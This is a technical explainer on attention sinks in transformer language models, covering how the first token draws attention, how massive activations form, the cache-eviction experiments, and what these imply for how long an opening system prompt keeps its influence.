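# Attention sinks, opening tokens and the persistence of early framing in language models

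## How a language model reads its context, and three ways the beginning can matter

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It bases its predictions on its context, which may hold an operator's instructions, a user's questions, documents and the model's own earlier replies. The beginning of the context can matter in three ways. In many models, the first item attracts a large share of a quantity called attention even when it means nothing, an effect that researchers named the attention sink. Models also often recall early material well, and an instruction or an answer near the start can shape much of what comes after it. Whether the sink explains much of the other two effects is an open question, since they could also come from other parts of the architecture, from the training data or from the text the model has already written.

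### From text to prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers from a fixed vocabulary. Many models, but not all, place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before everything else. This token has no meaning of its own. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually prepare training text. They join documents end to end, with markers at the boundaries, and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so a training sequence may well open in the middle of a sentence.

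Training consists of next-token prediction. At every position the network produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the network so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is then a product, with one factor for each token given all the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

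To write a reply, the model draws one token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the context and runs again. It then processes that token like any other token in the context.

Nearly all current language models are versions of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals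 the token's original vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added, so whatever a block adds stays until a later block cancels it.

The remaining ingredient is normalisation. Before each block, the network rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length, which keeps its direction and throws away its size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step as

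h_new = h + F(norm(h))

where h is the vector in the residual stream and F is either block. They note that this arrangement has stayed remarkably constant across major models. After the last layer, one more normalisation and one more matrix turn the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

### The attention formula

In an attention block, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much the first token draws on the second, and the value is what it draws. With the rule about later tokens written in as M, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues becomes

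Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and d is the number of coordinates in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when the vectors are long. For the token at position i, the output is a weighted sum of values, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αᵢvᵢ.

The softmax function produces the weights α by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a token's query matches three keys with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For any set of scores, the weights are all positive and sum to one. Subtracting ten from each score, which makes all three matches very poor, leaves the weights unchanged. A token's total attention therefore cannot fall below one, even when nothing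 in the context is relevant to it.

The term M is the causal mask, the rule that each token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. It adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, and since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those tokens get no weight. If the three scores above belonged to the second token, the mask would remove the third score and the weights would be 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one. Because of the mask, it is also the only token that every other token can attend to. Gu and colleagues point out that its internal vectors depend only on the token itself, so a BOS token has the same vectors in every conversation.

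Each attention block runs this computation in many parallel units called heads, each with its own matrices. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Elhage and colleagues stress that heads work independently and that each adds its result to the residual stream. They also separate two jobs within a head. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

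Only the mask makes the formula depend on word order, so models add positional information. The original transformer added a position-dependent pattern to each token's vector. The Llama models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them.

### One sequence for the whole conversation

Because of the causal mask, later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so software can compute them once and keep them in a key-value cache. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long contexts, describes two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. In the decode phase, it generates the reply token by token, computing a query only for the newest token and adding that token's keys and values to the cache. *Stateful KV Cache Management for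 LLMs* (2025) reports that the cache of Llama 2 7B takes about 1 GiB of memory for 2,048 tokens. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, so engineers have a reason to discard old entries.

Later text doesn't change the vectors cached for earlier text. An opening instruction has the same stored vectors whether the user goes on to ask for a recipe or for legal advice, although later tokens can draw on them differently through different queries.

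A chat template converts the separate messages of a chat into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, the template wraps each message in control tokens that mark its role as system, user or assistant. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, normally comes first, followed by user turns and replies in order. At the end, the template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A developer can also supply the first words of the reply, which the model then continues as if it had produced them. This practice is called prefilling, but it is unrelated to the prefill phase of the cache.

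Templates differ in how they open. *ELF* (2026), a paper on language models that interpret heart recordings, prints several examples. Llama 3.2's template starts with a BOS token and then the marker for the system role, whereas Qwen 2.5's starts directly with the marker that opens the system turn. In both, the first token is formatting and the operator's first word comes a few tokens later. Prompts commonly start with a system message. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), which analyses prompts from real program code, found that 64% of them have two messages, and that in 96% of those a system message comes first and a user message second.

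### Three claims about the beginning

*The first token receives a lot of attention.* This claim is about numbers inside the network, so a researcher can check it without looking at what the model writes. The researcher runs text through the model, records the attention weights in every head and averages those on position one.

*Models recall or prefer early content.* Researchers measure this behaviour by moving the same fact or answer option to different places in the context and counting how often the model retrieves or chooses it. Higher counts near the start are called a primacy effect, a term from the psychology of memory. Primacy can occur without attention. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports it in Mamba, a model that carries a running summary of the text forward and computes no attention weights, and *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space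 Models* (2025) reports it in related networks trained on an artificial memory task. In transformers, attention sinks and primacy may still be connected. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that disrupting layers with strong sinks reduced recall across the entire sequence. This suggests that those layers support recall in general, but it does not explain why recall is better near the start.

*Early instructions, descriptions or answers constrain later output.* Researchers can test this by changing the early text, keeping the later text the same and seeing whether the output changes. It can change even if the model has no preference for early positions. Suppose a system prompt includes an instruction to reply in French, and the model does so. The same instruction might have worked just as well at the end of the context, and the model may comply because it was trained on chats in which the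 assistant obeys the system role. A first answer can constrain a second because the model is continuing a text that already contains the first. Early text can also lose influence as a conversation grows. When that text is an instruction, researchers call this instruction drift.

The claim about attention does not imply the claim about instructions. In these templates, the heavily attended token is usually the BOS token or a formatting marker, and the instruction comes later. Because the attention weights in a head sum to one, attention to the BOS token leaves less for the system prompt.

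### Attention weight is not influence

Using attention weights to measure importance has a more basic problem. A token adds its weight multiplied by its value vector to a head's output, so the size of that vector matters as much as the weight. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and value vectors with lengths of 0.1, 2 and 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10, so the token with 80% of the attention adds the least. The reverse can also happen. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that had low weights and much longer value vectors.

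In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed how much this matters in BERT, an older transformer without a causal mask, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had reported that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, a marker between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector after the head's output matrix and found that the separator contributed little. Its weight and the length of its vector tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

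Later measurements on text-generating models agree with the BERT result, which alone would be weak evidence about chat models because BERT fills in missing words and does not write replies. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, and Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, report the same of the BOS token in Llama 3.1 8B. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In each, the median length of the first token's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

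A direct test of whether a model uses the first token's value vector is to set that vector to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did this in Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on nine benchmarks. Zeroing the vector only in heads where the first token receives more than 75% of the attention on average left the mean score almost unchanged, at 70.38 compared with 70.36. Zeroing it in every head lowered the mean to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing every head negligible, which is fair for the larger Qwen3-14B, whose score fell from 66.91 to 65.90, but hardly for the 8B model. The content of the first token therefore seems dispensable in the heads with the strongest sinks, but some other heads do use it.

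So the length of the value vector needs checking in each head. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the converse point that a heavily attended token with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Even a token with a value vector near zero has an indirect effect, because the attention weights sum to one. If it receives 0.8 of the attention, the rest of the context shares the remaining 0.2, and the head adds correspondingly less to the residual stream.

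## What an attention sink is and how it was found and measured

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The term dates from 2023, but two groups had already described the pattern in 2019 while looking for traces of grammar in attention weights.

### Null attention and no-op heads

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran sentences from Wikipedia through GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads more than 97% did. In a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average in their data, the first token would get 14% if each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. They suggested that tokens attend to the first one by default when they find nothing relevant elsewhere. They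 called this null attention and left it out of their analysis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured a similar share, 52%, in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

In BERT, the separator token plays the same role. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that separators receive over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They proposed that attending to a separator is a no-op, a way for a head to add almost nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. Separators also put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other, whereas they should attend broadly to the passage if they were collecting information about it for other heads to read.

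To test this, they estimated how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's predictions. From layer 5 on, where attention to separators becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect. BERT has no causal mask, and its separators come after the passages, so a sink can form without a causal mask and away from the first position. The mask may still explain why sinks in text-generating models form at the beginning.

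### The cache experiments of 2023

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) set out to run language models on conversations of unlimited length. An obvious way to limit the key-value cache is window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens. They found that this method failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the cache.

They measured the failure by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average prediction loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Llama-2-13B read a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 in its cache:

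| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first two caches are the same size and differ in only four tokens, so a shortage of context can't explain the collapse. Replacing the four opening tokens with line breaks removes any useful content they had, such as a book's title, but raises perplexity by only 0.20. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from having some tokens at the start, whatever they are.

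Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax function. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gave the first token more than half of its attention, except in the bottom two layers. If the first token receives 75% of the attention in some head, deleting it shrinks the softmax denominator to a quarter of its size. Every other token's weight then quadruples, and so does its contribution to the head's output. The same happens in many heads at once.

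The next-oldest token doesn't become the sink in its place, because the model computed that token's cached key when other tokens still preceded it. Similarly, in models that Gu and colleagues trained with a limited attention window, the first token of the whole text was a sink, but the oldest token in a later window typically was not. A slower alternative to window attention recomputes the keys and values of the entire window for every new token. It works well, presumably because the model then processes the oldest token in the window as the first.

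The damage from dropping the opening tokens varied a lot between models. Over 400,000 tokens of books, keeping the first four tokens lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 3,359.95 to 9.59, and Falcon-7B's only from 17.90 to 12.12. Only Llama 2 needed about four opening tokens in these tests, while one worked as well as four in Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models generally need about four, and attributed this to training text without a consistent first token. Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, found that the very first token attracts far more attention than the next few in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models.

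### StreamingLLM and the limits of its memory

StreamingLLM, the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, permanently keeps the first four tokens and fills the rest of the cache with the most recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the text, so the distances between positions never exceed the cache size, however long the text becomes. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, the method numbers these eight tokens from 0 to 7. For models with rotary position embeddings, it stores each key before rotation and applies the rotation at every step.

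With this cache, models from the Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens. The method was up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window. Xiao and colleagues then joined thousands of science exam questions into one stream. On the easier set, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 71.34% correctly with the cache and 3.58% with plain window attention, compared with 71.25% when it received each question separately.

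None of these results requires long-term memory. A model can predict the next word of a novel fairly well from the last thousand tokens, and it can answer an exam question without seeing the previous ones. To test memory, Xiao and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model for facts that had appeared a set number of tokens earlier. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, its accuracy was 85.80% for facts 460 tokens back and 75.30% at 1,840 tokens, but zero at 2,300, where the fact had left the cache. With a cache of 16,384 tokens, accuracy was 28.50% at 13,800 tokens and zero at 18,400.

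The same applies to a system prompt. Suppose the prompt takes up the first 500 tokens and the cache holds the first 4 and the latest 1,020. By the 1,520th token, the method has discarded all of the prompt except its first four tokens, which in many chat templates are mostly formatting. Later tokens attended to the prompt while it was in the cache, so their cached vectors could preserve traces of it. But accuracy on discarded facts was zero, so there is no evidence that specific details survive this way.

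Keeping the first four tokens was enough for the model to write fluently, but not to use the information in the rest of the opening. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on documents longer than its context. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it scored 18.7 when it saw the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens, and 11.6 when StreamingLLM kept the first 4 and last 3,496. When StreamingLLM kept the first 1,750 tokens, the score rose to 18.2.

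### The sink rate

Maps of attention weights are hard to compare when a model has a thousand heads. Gu and colleagues therefore introduced a single number, now usually called the sink rate. For each head, they average the weight that every token gives to the first one:

α₁ = (A₁,₁ + A₂,₁ + … + A_T,₁) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and Aᵢ,₁ is the attention from token i to token 1. The sink rate is the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

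sink rate = (number of heads with α₁ > ε) / (total number of heads)

In a text of four tokens, a head might give the first token weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the head counts as having a sink at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.8. Gu and colleagues mostly use 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. They acknowledge that no principle determines the right threshold, and say they wanted one that was strict but not too sensitive to text length.

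Length matters because the first token competes with every other token in the softmax. If the first token has a score of s and n other tokens have a score of 0, its share is

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If the sink has a score of 8 and 1,000 other tokens have scores of 0, the sink's share of attention is 2,981 / 3,981, or about 75%. With 100,000 other tokens, its share falls to 2,981 / 102,981, or about 3%. To keep 75%, eˢ would have to be three times the number of other tokens, which requires a score of about 12.6. Real scores aren't all zero, but the arithmetic shows why a fixed advantage in score produces a smaller share as the context grows. Gu and colleagues found that measured sink rates tend to fall with length, so two rates are comparable only if the texts are equally long.

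The sink rate also discards information. Khalil found that short texts draw the most attention to the first token and code draws the least, while Gu and colleagues found that the type of text hardly changed the sink rate. Both findings can be right, because a head whose average attention to the first token falls from 0.8 to 0.5 still counts as a sink at a threshold of 0.3. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that averaging over layers can hide a change that affects only the early layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that competing explanations of what the sink is for predict the same measurable pattern.

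*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, gives another definition, which can identify a sink at any position. It compares the total attention a token receives with the average for all tokens, so it can also detect the weaker sinks that form on full stops and line breaks. One published cut-off is 1,000 times the average. Because the attention weights each token assigns add up to one, the average total received is also one, and no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can reach that cut-off. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) instead adapts the threshold of Gu and colleagues to Mamba, which has no attention weights, by calculating how much each token contributes to later ones.

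### How common sinks are

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on ordinary text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and on a single token repeated 64 times. Their results, in percent of heads at a threshold of 0.3, were:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
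| Llama 3 8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

Sinks appear even in random text, so they don't depend on the context making sense. They disappear when the text repeats a single token, because Mistral and Llama models use position only when matching queries with keys. The tokens' vectors therefore start out identical, and they stay identical after every layer because any weighted average of identical value vectors gives the same result. Nothing then distinguishes the first token, so attention spreads out.

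GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so its first token remains distinct. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5 in GPT-2 XL, the sink moved to position 5. On repeated text, the sink rate fell to 1.44% at position 1 and rose to 57.63% at position 5. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, confirmed the contrast between GPT-2 and Llama 2. They also found that OpenAI's gpt-oss keeps its sink on repeated text, which they attribute to a learned term in its softmax.

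Training a model to follow instructions barely changed the sink rate in Llama 2 7B (92.47% in the base version, 92.88% in the chat version) or Llama 3 8B (99.02% and 98.85%). In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 97.49% to 88.34%. Base models haven't learned to obey an operator, yet their sinks are about as strong as those of chat models, or stronger, so a strong sink isn't enough to make a model follow its system prompt.

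Sinks also appear in small models, including one with 14 million parameters, and in recent designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token still acts as a sink in many heads of a model that attends only to the parts of the context it selects.

To see when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew, reaching a sink rate of 18.18%. The softmax and the causal mask are present from the first step, so they can't produce the sink without training. The amount of data also mattered, since the rate stayed below 1% in models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens, repeated many times.

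A strong sink isn't a sign of a better model, at least at this size. When Gu and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained for four times as many steps, the sink rate fell from 18.18% to 6.29%, while the loss on new text improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.67.

### Moving the sink

A token that always appears in the same place in training sequences can displace the first token as the sink. When Gu and colleagues placed the same token at the second position of every training sequence, the sink rate was 69.03% at that position and zero at the first. When they fixed the token at the third position, the sink moved there. The line-break experiment suggested that position matters and content doesn't, but these results show that this depends on what the model saw at the start of its training sequences.

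A fixed token becomes the sink only near the beginning, so an early position helps as well as a consistent token. Fu, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed tokens further along and found that the first token became the sink again when the fixed token was about 16 positions in.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ran a similar test of the BOS token on models with 120 million parameters. In a model trained without BOS, the sink formed on whatever token came first, at a rate of 65.15%. When every training sequence began with BOS, the rate was 90.84%. Removing BOS from that model's input lowered the rate to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, equivalent to raising perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

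The result with line breaks doesn't hold for every model. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers added BOS tokens before cutting the text into sequences. Most sequences therefore opened with an arbitrary token, and the model learned to use whatever came first. A model that has always seen BOS at the start may depend on that particular token.

### Model size and training length

Barbero and colleagues also compared the three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 170 prompts and a strict threshold of 0.8. The sink rate was 45.97% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73.49% in the one with 70 billion and 78.29% in the one with 405 billion. In their introduction they describe the last figure as almost 80% of the attention, but it is the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention. The first token's share of all attention is therefore at least about 63%,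 and probably higher.

These rates aren't comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.3. The rates clearly increase with model size, but three models are too few to establish why. The largest has almost four times as many layers as the smallest and 16 times as many heads, and the models may also differ in how Meta trained them.

Barbero and colleagues tested how the length of the training context affects sinks by training small models on 5 billion tokens each and varying only the sequence length. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens developed essentially no sinks. Longer sequences produced more of them, until the effect levelled off. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that the sink did not form when each token could attend only a short distance back.

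Barbero and colleagues had predicted both trends from their theory that sinks limit how much tokens mix information. They suggest that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. The experiment supports the link between sinks and context length, but it does not yet show that sinks are necessary, because all the models reached a similar loss and none had to learn long contexts without a sink.

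## How the first token comes to attract so much attention

Sinks appear only during training, so the learned weights must produce them. Sun and colleagues traced how the weights do this in the Llama and Qwen families. In the central step, a massive activation forms, meaning that a few coordinates of a token's internal vector take on extremely large values.

### Massive activations

Most values in the residual stream are small, but a few coordinates of a few tokens hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024), who call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Small models show the same pattern with smaller values.

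Massive activations almost always sit on the first token or on a delimiter, such as a full stop or a line break. They occupy the same few coordinates in every prompt, appear together and keep nearly fixed proportions to one another. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, which then carries them through the middle of the network. The blocks in between typically change these coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more late blocks then cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

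The depth at which this happens varies between models. Converted from blocks into layers, the results of Sun and colleagues for four Qwen models are:

| Model | Layers in total | Massive activations appear in layer | They disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

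In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's vector is far longer than the others from about the second layer. Sinks appear soon after the massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the jump in length occurs at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and that the first sinks appear in the next layer. They argue that massive activations always emerge in a single layer, although in Qwen2.5 7B they seem to emerge over two. Because sinks start late in Qwen3-4B, a sink rate averaged over the whole network understates how strong they are in later layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports a rate of 70.43% excluding only the first layer and 84.54% excluding the first eight.

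### How the first token acquires its massive activation

Because the first token attends only to itself, each head simply passes on that token's value vector. Adding up the heads, the whole attention block reduces to

attention(x₁) = W x₁

where x₁ is the first token's normalised vector and W is a matrix that combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. This matrix is the same for every prompt. For any later token, the output is a mixture of several value vectors, with weights that depend on the context.

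Mixing leaves a trace that later blocks can detect. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* models it by assuming that all value vectors have length 1 and that any two of them have an average cosine similarity of a. If a token spreads its attention with weights p₁, …, pₙ, the expected squared length of the output is

a + (1 − a)(p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Later tokens average several value vectors, and the average is shorter when the vectors point in different directions. If every value vector has length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0.5, the first token's output has length 1. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has an output with a squared length of 0.55, or a length of about 0.74. Real models show the same difference. In Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, the output of the first attention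 block had a length of 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token 64 places later.

The paper also cites experiments by Siquan Li and colleagues (2026), who blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became a sink, so isolation is enough to create one, even far from the beginning. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output also created a sink, but lengthening its vector did not.

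In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, the fixed matrix W turns the first token's vector towards a direction to which one early feed-forward block is extremely sensitive. Feed-forward blocks in Llama models compute

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where the three W's are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For tokens with massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that it changes very little, so the block multiplies two linear functions of x. Each coordinate k of the output is then approximately a quadratic form:

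F_k(x) ≈ xᵀ S_k x ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

S_k is a symmetric matrix built from the block's weights, λ_k is its largest eigenvalue and s is the corresponding unit eigenvector. The second approximation holds only in the few coordinates where massive activations appear, because their matrices have one eigenvalue that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These coordinates all share nearly the same s, so a vector that points along s activates them all at once, each in proportion to its λ_k.

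Squaring makes the block selective, because a token with ten times the projection onto s gets a hundred times the output. Normalisation has already given every x the same length, √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so the projection depends only on the angle between x and s. With 4,096 coordinates, a vector that points exactly along s has a squared projection of 4,096, compared with an average of 1 for a vector in a random direction.

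Shi and colleagues give the normalisation step a larger role than Sun and colleagues do. The step multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor, and at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large factors. The step therefore enlarges that vector more than those of other tokens. The feed-forward block, which is the main driver, then amplifies it further. The two accounts are compatible because Sun and colleagues count the same scale factors as part of the next matrix.

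Sun and colleagues tested whether the first token's identity matters by putting every vocabulary token in the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Depending on the model, 98.40% to 99.93% of tokens developed massive activations there (31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B), but they rarely did so in later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their vectors had probably changed little from their random initial values. Because almost any token develops massive activations in the first position, line breaks could replace the opening tokens in the streaming experiments on Llama 2.

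### Full stops, line breaks and repeated tokens

If isolation gives the first token its massive activations, a later token that attends mostly to itself should develop them too. Sun and colleagues found this in full stops and line breaks. The initial vectors of these tokens are almost parallel to the learned scale factors of an early normalisation step, which leaves them longer than other vectors. In several early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. Its attention output is therefore close to what it would have been in first position, and the feed-forward block that amplifies the first token amplifies it too. These tokens still attend slightly to others, which may be why they are less dependable sinks than the first token. Gu and colleagues note that the words and marks that become sinks differ between models.

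Repeated tokens give another check on this account. In Llama and Mistral models, every copy of a repeated token has the same internal vectors as the first. Gu and colleagues point out that every copy therefore has massive activations too, so attention spreads over many potential sinks.

### From massive activation to sink

Before the next attention block processes the first token, normalisation rescales its vector. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two with a value of 1,000 and the rest with a value of 1. Its length is about 1,416, and normalisation shrinks it to 64, the square root of 4,096. The two large coordinates become about 45 and the others about 0.045. In an ordinary vector with 1 in every coordinate, the values would stay at 1. Normalisation therefore limits the large values but also shrinks the others almost to zero, nearly erasing the information they held.

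The resulting vector is sparse, and it is almost constant across sink tokens because its large coordinates keep the same proportions. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations varied before the early feed-forward block, but their cosine similarities approached 1.0 after it. An attention block therefore receives nearly the same input from a sink token, regardless of which word or punctuation mark it was.

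A key is a linear function of this input, so the keys of sink tokens can vary very little. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, of which there are typically 128. Training can then shape the head's queries to point towards this nearly fixed key. In heads with a sink, most queries lie closer to the sink's key than to other keys, whereas in heads without one the two distances are about equal. The team's main evidence for this difference is a two-dimensional map of the queries and keys in one head of each kind, made with t-SNE, which can distort distances.

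Gu and colleagues provide firmer evidence from Llama 3 8B. They split the match between a query q and a key k into lengths and an angle:

q · k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ

The first token's key is much shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its score, but its angle with later queries is small enough to outweigh its shorter length. Suppose a query has length 20. The first key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, so their dot product is 80. Another key has length 15 and a cosine of 0.1, so its dot product with the query is 30. After division by √128, the scores are about 7.1 and 2.7, and the softmax gives the first token about 83 times as much attention as the other.

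The first token also has a short value vector. A sparse input makes this easy to learn along with a distinctive key direction, because the value matrix needs small weights only for the few large coordinates, which the key matrix can map to that direction.

### Sinks without massive activations

To find out which of these steps are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one component at a time. Their sink ratio resembles the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3, but it counts a head if any token in the first half of the text exceeds the threshold. They varied the normalisation as follows:

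| Normalisation | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

Sandwich normalisation also rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so no single block can add an enormous value. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. One large coordinate then can't shrink the others, and the step that makes the vector sparse and constant no longer works. The massive activations nearly disappeared, yet the sinks remained and perplexity did not get worse. Sun and colleagues saw that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, but did not work out how.

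Other experiments had similar results. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* describes a model with 1 billion parameters in which the first token could use only 16 coordinates of the residual stream and all other tokens could use only the rest. Its sink rate was above 71%, compared with 54.11% in a standard model, even though the first token's vector was much shorter. McClendon and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which weakening the training signal through the value vectors suppressed massive activations, but sinks persisted.

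The quadratic amplifier can also be replaced. With an older type of feed-forward block, the sink ratio was 69.3% and perplexity stayed at 10.1. When attention blocks replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the ratio was 73.9%, but perplexity rose to 10.8. In that model, the large values built up gradually over many layers and reached only 637.

The size of the heads had a much larger effect on sinks. Sun and colleagues kept 32 heads per layer and varied the number of dimensions in each:

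| Dimensions per head | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 10.3 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |

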